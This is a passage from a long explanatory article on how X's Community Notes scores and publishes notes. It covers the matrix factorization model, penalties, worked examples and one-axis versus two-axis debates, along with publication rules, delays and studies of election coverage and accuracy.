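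The researchers also had little data. After 45 weeks the pilot had produced 15,368 notes, with a median of four ratings each. They kept only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten, which left 124,241 ratings of 7,088 notes by 3,261 people. Those ratings cover about 0.5% of the possible rater-note pairs. Polis would fill in the missing ratings with averages, but matrix factorization fits only the ratings people gave, as the textbook chapter *Matrix Factorization* explains.

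### The rating model

Each rating becomes a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts that number as

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- μ, the global intercept, is a single number for the whole dataset. It reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- The rater intercept is one number per rater and measures leniency. Someone who finds nearly everything helpful has a high one.
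- The note intercept is one number per note. It measures how much better the note does than leniency and viewpoint would predict, and it is the bridging score that Community Notes uses.
- The rater factor is the rater's position on the axis of disagreement. It can be positive, negative or close to zero.
- The note factor measures which end of the axis a note appeals to, and how strongly.

Suppose μ and a rater's intercept are both 0.17, and a note has an intercept of 0.10 and a factor of 0.8. If the rater's factor is +0.5, the model predicts 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.84, which is close to "helpful". For an equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.5, the product of the rater's and note's factors is −0.40 instead of +0.40, so the prediction drops to 0.04.

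Film recommendation services use the same kind of model to predict which films suit which viewers, so the product of the factors is the useful part for them. Community Notes estimates the product so it can exclude it, and keeps the note intercept, which is the same for every reader.

### Fitting the model to the ratings

All these numbers are unknown at the start. The algorithm looks for the values that make the following sum, taken over all ratings, as small as possible:

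(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + rater intercept² + note intercept²) + 0.03 × (rater factor² + note factor²)

The first part is the squared prediction error. The rest is regularization, a penalty on large numbers that keeps the model from fitting random quirks in the data. Without it, one odd rating could give a note with five ratings an extreme score. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that this penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that each number is probably close to zero, then adjusting it to fit the evidence. The model therefore treats a new rater as neutral until enough ratings suggest otherwise. Goyal and colleagues see this as a vulnerability because support from raters who look neutral raises a note's score a lot.

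The algorithm finds the minimum by gradient descent, which means starting from rough values and improving them in many small steps. Let e be the error on one rating, the actual value minus the predicted one. That rating then moves the rater factor and the note intercept in proportion to these amounts:

- rater factor: e × note factor − 0.03 × rater factor
- note intercept: e − 0.15 × note intercept

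The same rating also changes the note factor, using the first formula with rater and note swapped. The factors must start at small random values, because if they were all zero, the first formula would give zero and they would never change. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted an extended version of the model to 212.9 million ratings from X's public data. The fitting took 300 passes over the ratings and about three hours on one graphics processor.

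These steps also produce the axis. If two notes' factors happen to start slightly above zero and a rater likes both notes more than the model predicted, both errors are positive, so both ratings move the rater in the positive direction. Someone who rejects both notes moves in the negative direction. The notes then move according to who liked them. After many rounds, raters end up close to those who judge the same notes alike and far from those they regularly disagree with. Unlike Polis, the algorithm never has to divide this line into clusters, so a moderate can be placed near the middle.

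No one labels the ends of the line left and right, and multiplying every factor by −1 leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a positive factor does not stand for any particular camp, as Goyal and colleagues stress. Even within one dataset, left may come out positive in one community and negative in another if the two rarely rate the same notes. X's code reduces this risk by fitting the model to one group of raters first and using the result as the starting point for everyone.

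X's viewpoint factor seems to follow politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, compared it with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it lines up with a left–right axis.

### Scoring a note as fitting a line

Once the raters' positions are known, the scoring of a single note becomes much simpler. One note barely changes the position of someone who has rated hundreds of others, so the rater numbers can stay fixed. Subtract μ and the rater intercept from each rating and call the result the adjusted rating. The model then reduces to

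adjusted rating = note intercept + note factor × rater factor

which is the equation of a straight line. Put each rater's position on the horizontal axis and the adjusted rating on the vertical one, then draw the best line through the points. Its slope is the note factor, and its height at zero, where a perfectly neutral rater would be, is the note intercept. Selvam and colleagues use this view to analyse how the score reacts to a new rating.

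In a simple example, two notes have ten ratings each, and every rater has a viewpoint factor of +0.5 or −0.5. The sum of μ and the rater intercept is 0.2 for everyone, so subtracting it turns a rating of 1 into 0.8 and a rating of 0 into −0.2.

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +0.5 | Nine rate it 1 | Four rate it 1, one rates it 0 |
| Raters at −0.5 | One rates it 0 | Four rate it 1, one rates it 0 |
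| Average rating | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Note factor (slope) | 0.90 | 0 |
| Note intercept (height at zero) | **0.30** | **0.52** |

P has nine adjusted ratings of 0.8 on the right and one of −0.2 on the left. A line through these points has a slope of 1 and an intercept, its height in the middle, of 0.3. The penalties reduce the slope to 0.90 and leave the intercept at about 0.30. Q's adjusted ratings average 0.6 on both sides, so its line is flat, and the penalty lowers its intercept from 0.6 to 0.52. A note needs an intercept above about 0.40 to appear publicly, so only Q passes, although P has the higher average rating.

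The exact figures come from two equations. Write x for the rater factors, y for the adjusted ratings, N for their number, m for the slope and b for the height at zero. The loss is smallest when

(Σx² + 0.03N) · m + Σx · b = Σxy

Σx · m + 1.15N · b = Σy

For P, these equations become 2.8m + 4b = 3.7 and 4m + 11.5b = 7. For Q, they become 2.8m = 0 and 11.5b = 6.

Goyal and colleagues also describe the note intercept as an average that the penalty pulls towards zero. They subtract the part that the factors explain from each adjusted rating, add up the results, and divide by slightly more than the number of ratings. Each of P's nine helpful ratings contributes 0.35 and the unhelpful one contributes 0.25. Their sum, 3.4, divided by 11.5 gives 0.30 again.

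Every rating counts equally in that average only while the slope stays fixed. If P's lone critic changes their rating from 0 to 1, the slope falls sharply and the note intercept rises from 0.30 to 0.59. If one of the nine supporters changes from 1 to 0 instead, the intercept falls only to 0.25. The rating from the under-represented side has about six times the effect, for the same reason that Maria's rating was decisive in Meta's example. The score of a note rated mostly by one side can therefore depend on very few people.

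The threshold is harder to reach when raters are more lenient. In X's data, Selvam and colleagues put both μ and the average rater intercept at 0.17, so a typical offset is 0.34 rather than 0.2. With that offset, a note with equal numbers of raters at +0.5 and −0.5 needs about 80% helpful ratings to reach 0.40. With all helpful ratings, it would reach only 0.57.

The line also allows a comparison with the Polis and Remesh scores. When raters sit at two points equally far from zero, and the penalties are left out, the note intercept is the average of the two sides' mean ratings, minus the offset. Each side has the same weight however many raters it has, as with Remesh's minimum-approval score. But unlike a minimum, an average lets high ratings on one side make up for low ratings on the other. Suppose all ten raters at +0.5 find a note helpful and only four of ten at −0.5 do. With the offset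 back at 0.2 and the penalties included, the note intercept is about 0.43, which is above the threshold even though most of one side rejected the note. X uses a further rule to catch such notes. Andreou and Sirivianos report that the deployed system also requires the note factor, which is the line's slope, to stay within 0.5 of zero, and this note's slope is 0.54.

X's publication decisions closely follow the intercept, as one would expect, since X's rule uses it. To check their method, Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a one-dimensional version of the model and compared its note intercepts with X's decisions. Given a randomly chosen published note and a randomly chosen rejected one, the published note has the higher intercept 99.3% of the time. The note factor alone predicts the decision no better than chance.

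### Why intercepts cost more than factors

Textbook matrix factorization applies the same penalty to every learned number, but Community Notes penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors (0.15 versus 0.03). *Birdwatch* gives these values, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), which reproduces X's published algorithm, also uses them.

The difference matters most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose ten raters, all at −0.5, rate a note 1. The note may be helpful to everybody, or it may just suit people at −0.5. The ratings don't show which, because all ten points lie in the same place and any line through it fits them equally well. The penalties therefore determine which line the algorithm chooses.

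| Penalty on intercepts | Penalty on factors | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.31 | 0.63 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.83 | 0.33 |

With equal penalties, the algorithm attributes most of the support to the note's general helpfulness, and the note passes 0.40 without any ratings from the other side. The actual penalties favor a steep slope, so the algorithm attributes more than half of the support to viewpoint, and the note stays below the threshold. It can still pass later if people on the other side also find it helpful.

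Wojcik and colleagues chose this deliberately. They considered showing a poor note worse than missing a good one, because poor notes would damage the community and the company's reputation. As a result, a good note may stay hidden if the people who saw it first were too similar.

The strength of the penalty also depends on how the algorithm adds it up. The figures so far count it once per rating, as Selvam and colleagues do in their loss function. They say that X's production system instead multiplies each note's penalties by the average number of ratings per note in the whole dataset, so a note with few ratings has a heavy penalty relative to its evidence. That average was about 91 in the data Andreou and Sirivianos used. At that level, Q would score only 0.25 with its ten ratings and would need about 30 in the same proportions to pass 0.40. With 100 ratings each, P and Q would return to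 about 0.30 and 0.53, so the contrast between them does not depend on how the penalty is added up.

Andreou and Sirivianos describe X's convention differently, with each penalty counted only once per note. The two accounts conflict, and the Selvam paper's is probably more reliable because most of its authors work on X's system.

### When a bad rating raises the score

Selvam and colleagues found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, which violates a property known as monotonicity. In the earlier example, ten raters at −0.5 all rate a note 1. Suppose an eleventh rater joins them further out on the same side, at −1.

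| Eleventh rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.83 | 0.33 |
| 1 ("helpful") | −0.64 | 0.39 |
| 0 ("not helpful") | −0.10 | **0.57** |

The hostile rating lifts the note well above 0.40, while a friendly one from the same person would have left it just below.

The eleventh rating greatly weakens the partisan explanation for the first ten, that people on the negative side like the note because it suits them. If that were true, someone even further out on that side should like it more, but the eleventh rater doesn't. The slope therefore flattens almost to zero, and the note intercept has to rise to account for the ten helpful ratings. On the graph, the new point pulls down the far left end of the line, and the line pivots so that its height at zero increases. Without penalties, the line would pass through both the first ten ratings and the eleventh and reach 1.8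 at zero, which is far too high because the adjusted ratings can't exceed 0.8.

This is somewhat reasonable, since a note may be less partisan than it first looked if the most committed people on one side dislike it while their milder allies support it. But in this example, no neutral raters or opponents have rated the note, so the model estimates their ratings by extending a straight line from the ratings it has.

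Selvam and colleagues derive the exact condition under which a 0 gives a higher note intercept than a 1 from the same person. Let x̄ be the average position of the N existing raters, s² the variance of their positions, and x the position of the new rater. The condition is

s² < x̄ · (x − x̄) − 0.03 · (1 + 1/N)

The right-hand side can be positive only if the new rater is on the same side of zero as the existing average and further from zero. The existing raters must also be close enough together. In the example the right-hand side is about 0.22 and the variance is zero, so the condition holds easily.

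An unhelpful rating can raise a note more than a helpful one even when the note already has a critic on the other side. If a rater at +1 also rated note P, a rating of 1 (helpful) would raise the note's intercept from 0.30 to 0.31, while a rating of 0 (unhelpful) would raise it to 0.36. Selvam and colleagues say cases where an unhelpful rating is the best way to raise a note are rare, and call the property arguably undesirable.

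X's live system blocks both examples because it also requires at least four helpful ratings from raters on each side of zero. The one-sided note has none from the positive side, and P has none from the negative side. The note intercept formula still has the flaw, but the rating requirement prevents notes with such one-sided support from becoming public.

### Why there is only one axis

The model could also use two or more factors per rater and per note. With two, each rater would be a point on a map instead of on a line, and the product would become a sum of products, one for each dimension. In the pilot, Wojcik and colleagues tried a second factor, which reduced the typical prediction error on held-out ratings by about 4%, from 0.076 to 0.073. They decided that this was too little to justify the risk of fitting noise in a small dataset, and that more factors would make the results harder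 to interpret and replicate.

If the model uses two factors, their axes can be rotated together without changing its predictions, so someone has to decide which directions to treat as meaningful. With one factor, the only such change is swapping the two ends of the axis.

Wojcik and colleagues expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew. Andreou and Sirivianos used data from June 2026 with about 1,700 times as many ratings as the pilot's, yet every model in X's system still represents viewpoint with a single factor. Lack of data is therefore a weaker reason for using one factor than it was, at least for the dataset as a whole. Goyal and colleagues argue that data on individuals are still sparse, since a typical rater has rated less than 1% of all notes, and that additional factors could fit noise rather than real differences of opinion. They also point to the US Congress,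 where a single dimension explains more than 83% of the variation in recorded votes.

Selvam and colleagues give a reason for using a single axis that would still apply with more data. A second axis might capture writing style, tone or the use of humour. The algorithm would then require agreement between people who enjoy jokes in notes and people who don't, which is not the divide Community Notes was meant to bridge. A single axis captures the strongest disagreement, which on X is usually political.

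Andreou and Sirivianos argue that a single axis misses an important divide. They fitted the model with two factors and interpret the first as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions, such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two people can vote for the same party and still differ sharply on whether to believe a health agency. If both find a note helpful, it has bridged that disagreement, but a model with one political axis puts them at the same point and doesn't count their agreement as bridging.

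The omission can also make a note look more widely accepted than it is. Suppose ten raters are all at the centre of the political axis, but only nine trust health agencies. Those nine rate a note 1, and the sceptic rates it 0. With the same offset of 0.2 as before, all ten raters are neutral in the one-axis model, their average rating is 0.9, and the note intercept is 0.61. If the model also had an axis for trust, with the nine at +0.5 and the sceptic at −0.5, the case would be the same as note P, with an intercept of 0.30.

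The evidence for a second axis is fairly good. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding it improved predictions of ratings they had held out of the fit, while a third axis added little. They also learned a second rater dimension from one set of topics and used it to successfully predict ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine, which they had excluded. This suggests the dimension reflects more than a note's topic, though they acknowledge it doesn't prove that the dimension shared across topics is trust in institutions. On the comparison with Congress, they cite research showing that strongly polarized parties can make votes look one-dimensional even when legislators differ on several underlying issues.

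It is much less clear that X's choice keeps good notes hidden. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters along the political axis. X had published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis and only 11.7% of those furthest from it. But the one-axis and two-axis models give the furthest notes the same low note intercept, so adding the second axis would not by itself have led X to publish them. Some of them may be less helpful. The one-axis model loses the information that people at one end of the second axis support these notes, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether such notes should be published.

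## From a score to a displayed note

To be published on X, a note needs an intercept above 0.40, but that isn't enough. X decides whose ratings count before it computes the score, and it applies several more rules afterward. Suppose someone posts that California has made it illegal for voters to show ID, and a contributor writes a note that links to the state's voting rules. Other users will see the note only if it passes every step.

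### Who may write and rate

Contributors need an account active for at least six months, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). At first they can only rate notes. X gives each of them a rating impact score, which rises when their ratings match a note's final status. They may write notes once the score reaches 5, so the author of the voter-ID note has already shown some skill at predicting what other people will agree on.

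New contributors' ratings don't count until they have made at least ten, according to the Community Notes guide to contributor scores. The algorithm needs some history to judge how similar a person's ratings are to other people's.

### Two rounds of scoring

In the first round, X fits the rating model to the ratings of everyone who has reached that minimum, which gives each note a provisional score and outcome. X then checks how often each rater's ratings matched the outcomes. *Community Notes by X*, an online explainer, puts the pass mark at about two thirds. If a rater matched the outcome on 18 of 30 notes, or 60%, X leaves all of that person's ratings out of the second round, including the one on the voter-ID note.

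People can also lose their vote because of notes they have written. X takes the share of a person's notes that became Helpful and subtracts five times the share that became Not Helpful, counting only notes with at least five ratings. If the result is below zero, the person loses their vote. Someone with 20 such notes, one of them Not Helpful, needs at least five Helpful ones to keep their vote.

The second round fits the model again to the remaining ratings, and X uses the new intercepts for its decisions. In its technical guide, the Community Notes team (2025) describes the filter as a way to keep raters who have repeatedly identified Helpful notes that bridge perspectives. The filter should remove careless and hostile raters, but it is somewhat circular, because X judges raters against first-round results that their own ratings helped produce. A rater who is often right when most others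 are wrong fails the test, as does one who clicks at random.

### Helpful, Not Helpful or neither

Besides meeting the intercept requirement, a note needs a factor within 0.5 of zero and at least four helpful ratings from each side to earn Helpful status. The minimum of four applies regardless of the percentage of raters who find the note helpful. If 40 raters on the positive side and all three raters on the negative side find the voter-ID note helpful, it stays hidden until a fourth person on the negative side rates it helpful.

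X assigns Not Helpful status when even the upper confidence bound of a note's score, the highest value that the ratings make plausible, is too low. In February 2025 the company added a simpler rule based on the note's helpfulness ratio on each side, which is roughly the share of helpful ratings. A note is Not Helpful under this rule if each side has at least three raters, neither ratio exceeds 0.4, and the average of the two does not exceed 0.3. Ratios of 0.4 and 0.2 meet both limits, but 0.4 and 0.3 average 0.35, which is too high.

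A note with ratios of 0.9 and 0 meets neither set of conditions, so it keeps the status that every note starts with, Needs More Ratings, however many ratings it collects. Despite its name, this status also covers notes that hundreds of people have rated and disagreed about.

Raters can also explain their rating by choosing tags such as "cites good sources" or "note not needed". If the "incorrect" tag is surprisingly popular among raters who would normally be unlikely to choose it, the note needs a higher score to become Helpful, and a strong enough signal blocks it entirely. An "incorrect" tag on the voter-ID note is more informative from people who usually like such notes than from people who reject them all. After the first round, X also runs another matrix factorization to look for agreement that a note is abusive or harassing.

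### Separate models for regions and topics

The March 2025 version of the guide describes several models that run side by side. The Core model covers places where Community Notes is well established, such as the United States. It uses ratings from people in those places on notes that got most of their ratings there. An Expansion model covers areas where the program launched recently. Keeping the two separate prevents a wave of new raters in one country from shifting the Core model's axis before X knows much about them.

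Topic models divide the data by subject. X assigns posts to a topic when they contain certain seed terms, then trains a classifier on those posts to find others on the same topic. It removes the seed terms during training so the classifier learns from the rest of the text. X then runs a separate matrix factorization for each topic, using only that topic's notes and ratings. These models skip the rater filter because it would leave too few ratings for a confident prediction.

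A topic model has only one axis, but it learns that axis from ratings on its topic, so the divide it finds can differ from the Core model's. This partly addresses the concern that a single political axis misses other disagreements. X reconciles all the models' results to give each note one status.

### The waiting period and the two-week lock

Since March 2025, X has waited 30 minutes before displaying any note that meets all the conditions. During that time, it shows the note to contributors as a preview so that more of them can rate it.

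X also tries to predict which notes will lose Helpful status soon after they gain it. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, trained on earlier notes that qualified at some point. The inputs include the numbers of helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings from positive, neutral and negative raters, and how widely the positions of the supportive raters vary. X may delay a note that looks unstable by up to 180 minutes, up from 30. It also raised the limit on the share of stable notes the model may delay from 25% to 60%. X evidently accepted delaying more stable notes so that fewer notes would appear and then vanish.

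Many notes disappeared after X displayed them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them (10.0%), but 30.2% of those later lost Helpful status. Only 7.0% of all the notes were displayed and kept that status.

Displaying a note changes who rates it and how. The number of ratings rises sharply once it appears. People who usually agree with the note's author then tend to support it, and those who usually disagree tend to reject it. Notes on health and politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear. These data end before X extended the waiting period, so they can't show whether the longer wait helps. Previewing a note to contributors may not provoke the same reaction as displaying it publicly under a popular post.

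X locks a note's status when the note is two weeks old. Meta also uses two weeks, but counts from publication. Until then, a note on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can disappear and come back as new ratings arrive. Meta lets the person whose post received the note request another review, in which different contributors rate the note. If they agree that the note is unhelpful, Meta takes the note down.

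### How many notes get through

Most notes never reach the public. Selvam and colleagues counted every note that X had released up to January 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers a more recent period and gives separate results for human and automated writers. The table combines these results.

| Status | All notes to January 2025 | September 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
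| Helpful | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Not Helpful | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Needs More Ratings | 88.1% | 78.9% |
| No status yet | not listed | 7.5% |
| Number of notes | 1.85 million | 423,915 |

Raters are much more generous than the low publication rate suggests. In the data to January 2025, 59.7% of all ratings were "helpful". Few notes are published because helpful ratings alone are not enough to meet the requirements, and many notes get little attention.

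The results look slightly better when counted by post instead of by note, because a post can attract several notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note received a Helpful one between January 2021 and January 2025. Some of the hidden notes are also no loss to readers, since the writers of nearly 18% of the human-written notes in R Street's data classified the post as not misleading.

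The Helpful share peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% by May 2025, according to Truong and colleagues. R Street's figure of 9.6% suggests a modest recovery, but automated writers account for part of it. The share for human writers alone was 8.9%.

The supply of ratings is a likely constraint. X had about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, but *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) found that the numbers of ratings and active raters had been roughly flat for two years. Writers also leave sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who wrote their first in late 2024. People whose notes never appear are less likely to continue, so a low publication rate may drive contributors away.

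Meta's program shows a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. In September 2025, the company said that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes and that it had published 6% of them, or around 900.

### How long a note takes

Estimates of the delay vary because researchers measure different things. Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours for notes published up to January 2025. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its Helpful note, using data from their research institute, ISD, for March 2024 to March 2025. R Street's median for the following autumn and winter was about six hours.

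Much of that apparent improvement comes from the choice of starting point. R Street measured from when someone wrote the note, so it left out the time between the post and the note. It also included notes that ended up Not Helpful. The average in its data was 21 to 22 hours, far above the median, because a minority of notes take very long. Among notes that got a verdict, one in ten took about 45 hours or more.

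Delays can be longest when many false claims spread at once. De la Fuente and colleagues examined widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which hit the United States in 2024. Only 10% of the claims in their sample received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. Most of a post's views come in its first hours, so an accurate note often appears after many readers have seen the post.

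### NewsGuard's study of election claims

In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, reported that X had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections, including the false claim about voter ID in California. Elon Musk had promoted at least four of the claims, and none of those posts carried a note.

The percentage refers to posts, not separate claims. An AFP story in The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), says NewsGuard identified "dozens" of posts, 13 of which had notes. If those 13 posts make up the remaining 6.9%, the sample contained 188 or 189 posts. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), posts spreading 23 of 27 viral falsehoods went unflagged, so all 13 notes would have concerned the other four.

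It is less clear how NewsGuard chose the posts. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that AFP gave no sample size, dates or method. NewsGuard also ran an election tracker, which by October 19 had found 382 appearances of 27 false claims on 12 platforms, with 55% of those appearances on X. But the tracker doesn't show how many posts the 93.1% is based on. Because the sampling method is unknown, the 93.1% describes only the posts NewsGuard examined and isn't a reliable rate for all false election posts on X. Some of the posts may also have received notes after NewsGuard checked them.

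There is no matching figure for Meta. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviewed the notes on Meta's platforms during the same election and found that they did reach politicians' posts, but that some were not fact checks.

### Why a false post has no note

NewsGuard's percentage doesn't show what went wrong. Perhaps nobody wrote a note, too few people rated the note, or raters from the two sides disagreed. X publishes its notes and ratings, so anyone with NewsGuard's list of posts could check what happened to each post. Until someone does, older studies give a rough idea of the causes.

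Missing notes were part of the problem in the 2024 election. The news site Indicator found many checkable claims without any notes, including hundreds that users had shared in X's Election Integrity Community. The posts with the most notes in its sample concerned celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and relatively uncontroversial. Contributors choose what to write about and can skip the hard cases.

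Fortune (2024) reports on another sample from that election. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, examined 283 misleading posts about the election and found that X did not display an accurate note on 209 of them, or 74%. Truong and colleagues say that accurate notes existed for these posts, so the obstacle came after people had written the notes.

A shortage of ratings is harder to separate from a lack of agreement, because the status Needs More Ratings covers both. The undisplayed notes in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* averaged 69 ratings each, compared with 183 for displayed ones. That is enough for many of them to have been fairly assessed, though a few heavily rated notes could be raising the average.

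R Street tried to split the waiting notes directly, but only those by automated writers. It classed 7,040 of these, about 31%, as under-reviewed. The rest carried the label FIRM_REJECT in X's data, which R Street takes to mean that support came from one side. Even if that is correct, it doesn't settle the question, because the other side may have rejected the note or may not have rated it. R Street says in one place that further ratings could still rescue such notes and in another that they could not.

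The share of notes that become Helpful also varies by subject. Among human-written notes, it was 5.7% for politics and 11.2% for celebrities and entertainment. De la Fuente and colleagues likewise found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. Using a language-model classifier and a manual check of 50 notes, they estimate that about half of Helpful notes concerned "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle. Disagreement between the two sides would explain this pattern, but the publication rates alone can't rule out that political notes are worse on average.

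### X's attempts to speed things up

X has made several changes since late 2025 that address different causes. To get more notes written, it now lets people who request one explain why the post needs it. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. When a contributor requests a note, an AI system drafts one and can revise it as contributors rate it and suggest improvements. Ordinary notes have no such process, so a collaborative draft that annoys one side might be more likely to end up with wording both sides can accept.

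Other changes concern the rating stage. X is experimenting with early previews of notes that have few ratings so far but strongly positive ones from people with different perspectives. It has also tested a scoring method, the "Gaussian Model", on a random group of users, and says the method could surface many more helpful notes. De la Fuente and colleagues link a scoring pilot that X announced in November 2025 to public criticism of X's slowness.

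During this period, the median time from writing to verdict in R Street's data fell from 7.5 hours in September 2025 to about five hours in early 2026. Several of the changes overlapped, and R Street did not test their effects separately, so it is unclear which helped.

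## How accurate the selection is when raters are honest

The Community Notes algorithm selects notes that raters with different viewpoints agree are helpful. No step in the process directly measures whether a note is true, which is what most readers want to know.

Suppose a post exaggerates the side effects of a vaccine. A note correcting the manufacturer's name is true but not very helpful. A note claiming that the vaccine has no side effects is false, but it may look helpful to many people. A note giving the correct rate of side effects is both true and helpful, but raters won't agree on it if one side distrusts the health agency it cites.

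### Why agreement can be evidence of accuracy

The argument for trusting agreement is that opposing biases cancel. Some raters overestimate a note because it suits their politics, and others underestimate it because it doesn't. If both groups still find the note helpful, politics can't explain their agreement. Truong and colleagues argue that such a note must be truly helpful, unless its raters are unusually lenient.

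Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows how a majority's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its members. If 101 people each judge a claim correctly 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a misconception is so common that each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and asking more people makes it even less likely to be right. Goyal and colleagues warn that the theorem's assumptions, which include equal competence and independence, rarely hold in politics.

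Bridging removes errors that only one side makes, which a simple majority vote would not. It does not remove errors that both sides share. It also hides true notes that one side rejects, because the algorithm attributes one-sided support to viewpoint. Agreement between the sides is therefore better evidence that a published note is right than disagreement is evidence that a hidden note is wrong.

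Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument in *Auditing the Auditors*, proving that the rating model recovers each note's true helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow. The proof assumes that the model describes people's judgments correctly, that raters report what they really think, and that their errors are independent and average out to zero. It also assumes that who rates which note is random, whereas on X people choose what to rate.

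### Checks of real notes

Crowds can judge accuracy well under good conditions. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which a small, politically balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a similar conclusion about small, diverse groups. But *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) points out that people who can spot misinformation may still choose to vote for their side.

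The most direct evidence about Community Notes comes from a study of COVID-19 vaccine notes in the medical journal JAMA. According to *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, the researchers randomly sampled 205 notes from the year after December 2022. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partly accurate and one note (0.5%) inaccurate. About half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and only 7% relied on weak ones such as blogs or tabloids.

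This is a very good result, but it covers only one subject, and one with a lot of published research. CIDRAP also doesn't give separate figures for the notes the algorithm selected and those it rejected, so the accuracy may be due as much to careful writers as to the bridging score.

A wider check of health notes produced a lower figure. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge 634 health notes with Helpful status on three successive tests: whether the cited evidence was relevant, whether the note represented it correctly, and whether the note helped readers assess the post. Only 73% passed all three. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy.

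A true note fails if its link is irrelevant or the judge finds it unhelpful, so the 27% of notes that failed were not necessarily all false. If 90% of notes pass each test independently, only 73% pass all three, so a modest error rate among the judges could explain part of the shortfall.

Another check is whether notes appear on the right posts. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and on 1.6% of those it judged true. Grok gave the two verdicts about equally often, so roughly four in five of these notes were on posts it judged false.

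The remaining fifth aren't necessarily mistakes, because a post can be literally true and still mislead, and Grok can be wrong. In a sample of these verdicts, Perplexity, another AI system, agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" ones and 80% of its "false" ones. Human experts are an imperfect standard too. In a study that Wack and Warren cite, three professional fact-checkers assessed 188 posts and agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time, barely more often than an earlier version of Grok agreed with them.

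This study also found a problem that better scoring would not fix. X does not allow Helpful status for notes that say a post is not misleading, so none of the 2,981 notes that contributors wrote vouching for posts users had questioned could earn it. X says it plans to change this. Until it does, Community Notes can't reassure readers that a post is true, even though Grok judged about half of the questioned posts to be true.

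### Sources, slant and professional fact-checkers

Raters may lack the time or knowledge to check a claim themselves, so a note's sources matter a lot. Solovev and Pröllochs analysed 41,128 notes from October 2022 to June 2023 and found that a link to an outside source multiplied the odds of a helpful vote by 2.33, the largest effect of any feature they examined. A note with a 50% chance of a helpful vote without a link would have a 70% chance with one.

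Raters were also about 10% less likely to find a note helpful if it cited a highly biased source rather than one with little bias. These bias scores came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and covered about half of the links. Slanted sources from either side lowered a note's support, with left-leaning sources lowering it slightly more. This is reassuring because notes cited left-leaning sources far more often than right-leaning ones, and raters might also have preferred them.

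On political posts, however, how biased a source was made no significant difference. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because the study counted all votes together. If raters on one side like a partisan source and the other side rejects it, the total may hardly change, but the algorithm can still detect the split and keep the note hidden.

Links to professional fact-checkers raised support more than links to any other type of source. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* that at least 5% of 664,000 English notes linked to a fact-checker. The share was 7% among Helpful notes and 1% among Not Helpful ones. A previous study had put the overall share at only 1.2%, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checking organizations and counted newspapers' fact-checking departments as ordinary news.

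Notes depend on fact-checkers more for some claims than for others. Borenstein and colleagues had GPT-4 examine 8,000 Helpful notes, half of which linked to a fact-checker. Of the notes with a link, 44% answered a claim that was part of a broader narrative or conspiracy theory, compared with 22% of the others. A contributor can often show that a photograph is old by finding the original, but rebutting an elaborate theory about vaccines takes research that few volunteers can do.

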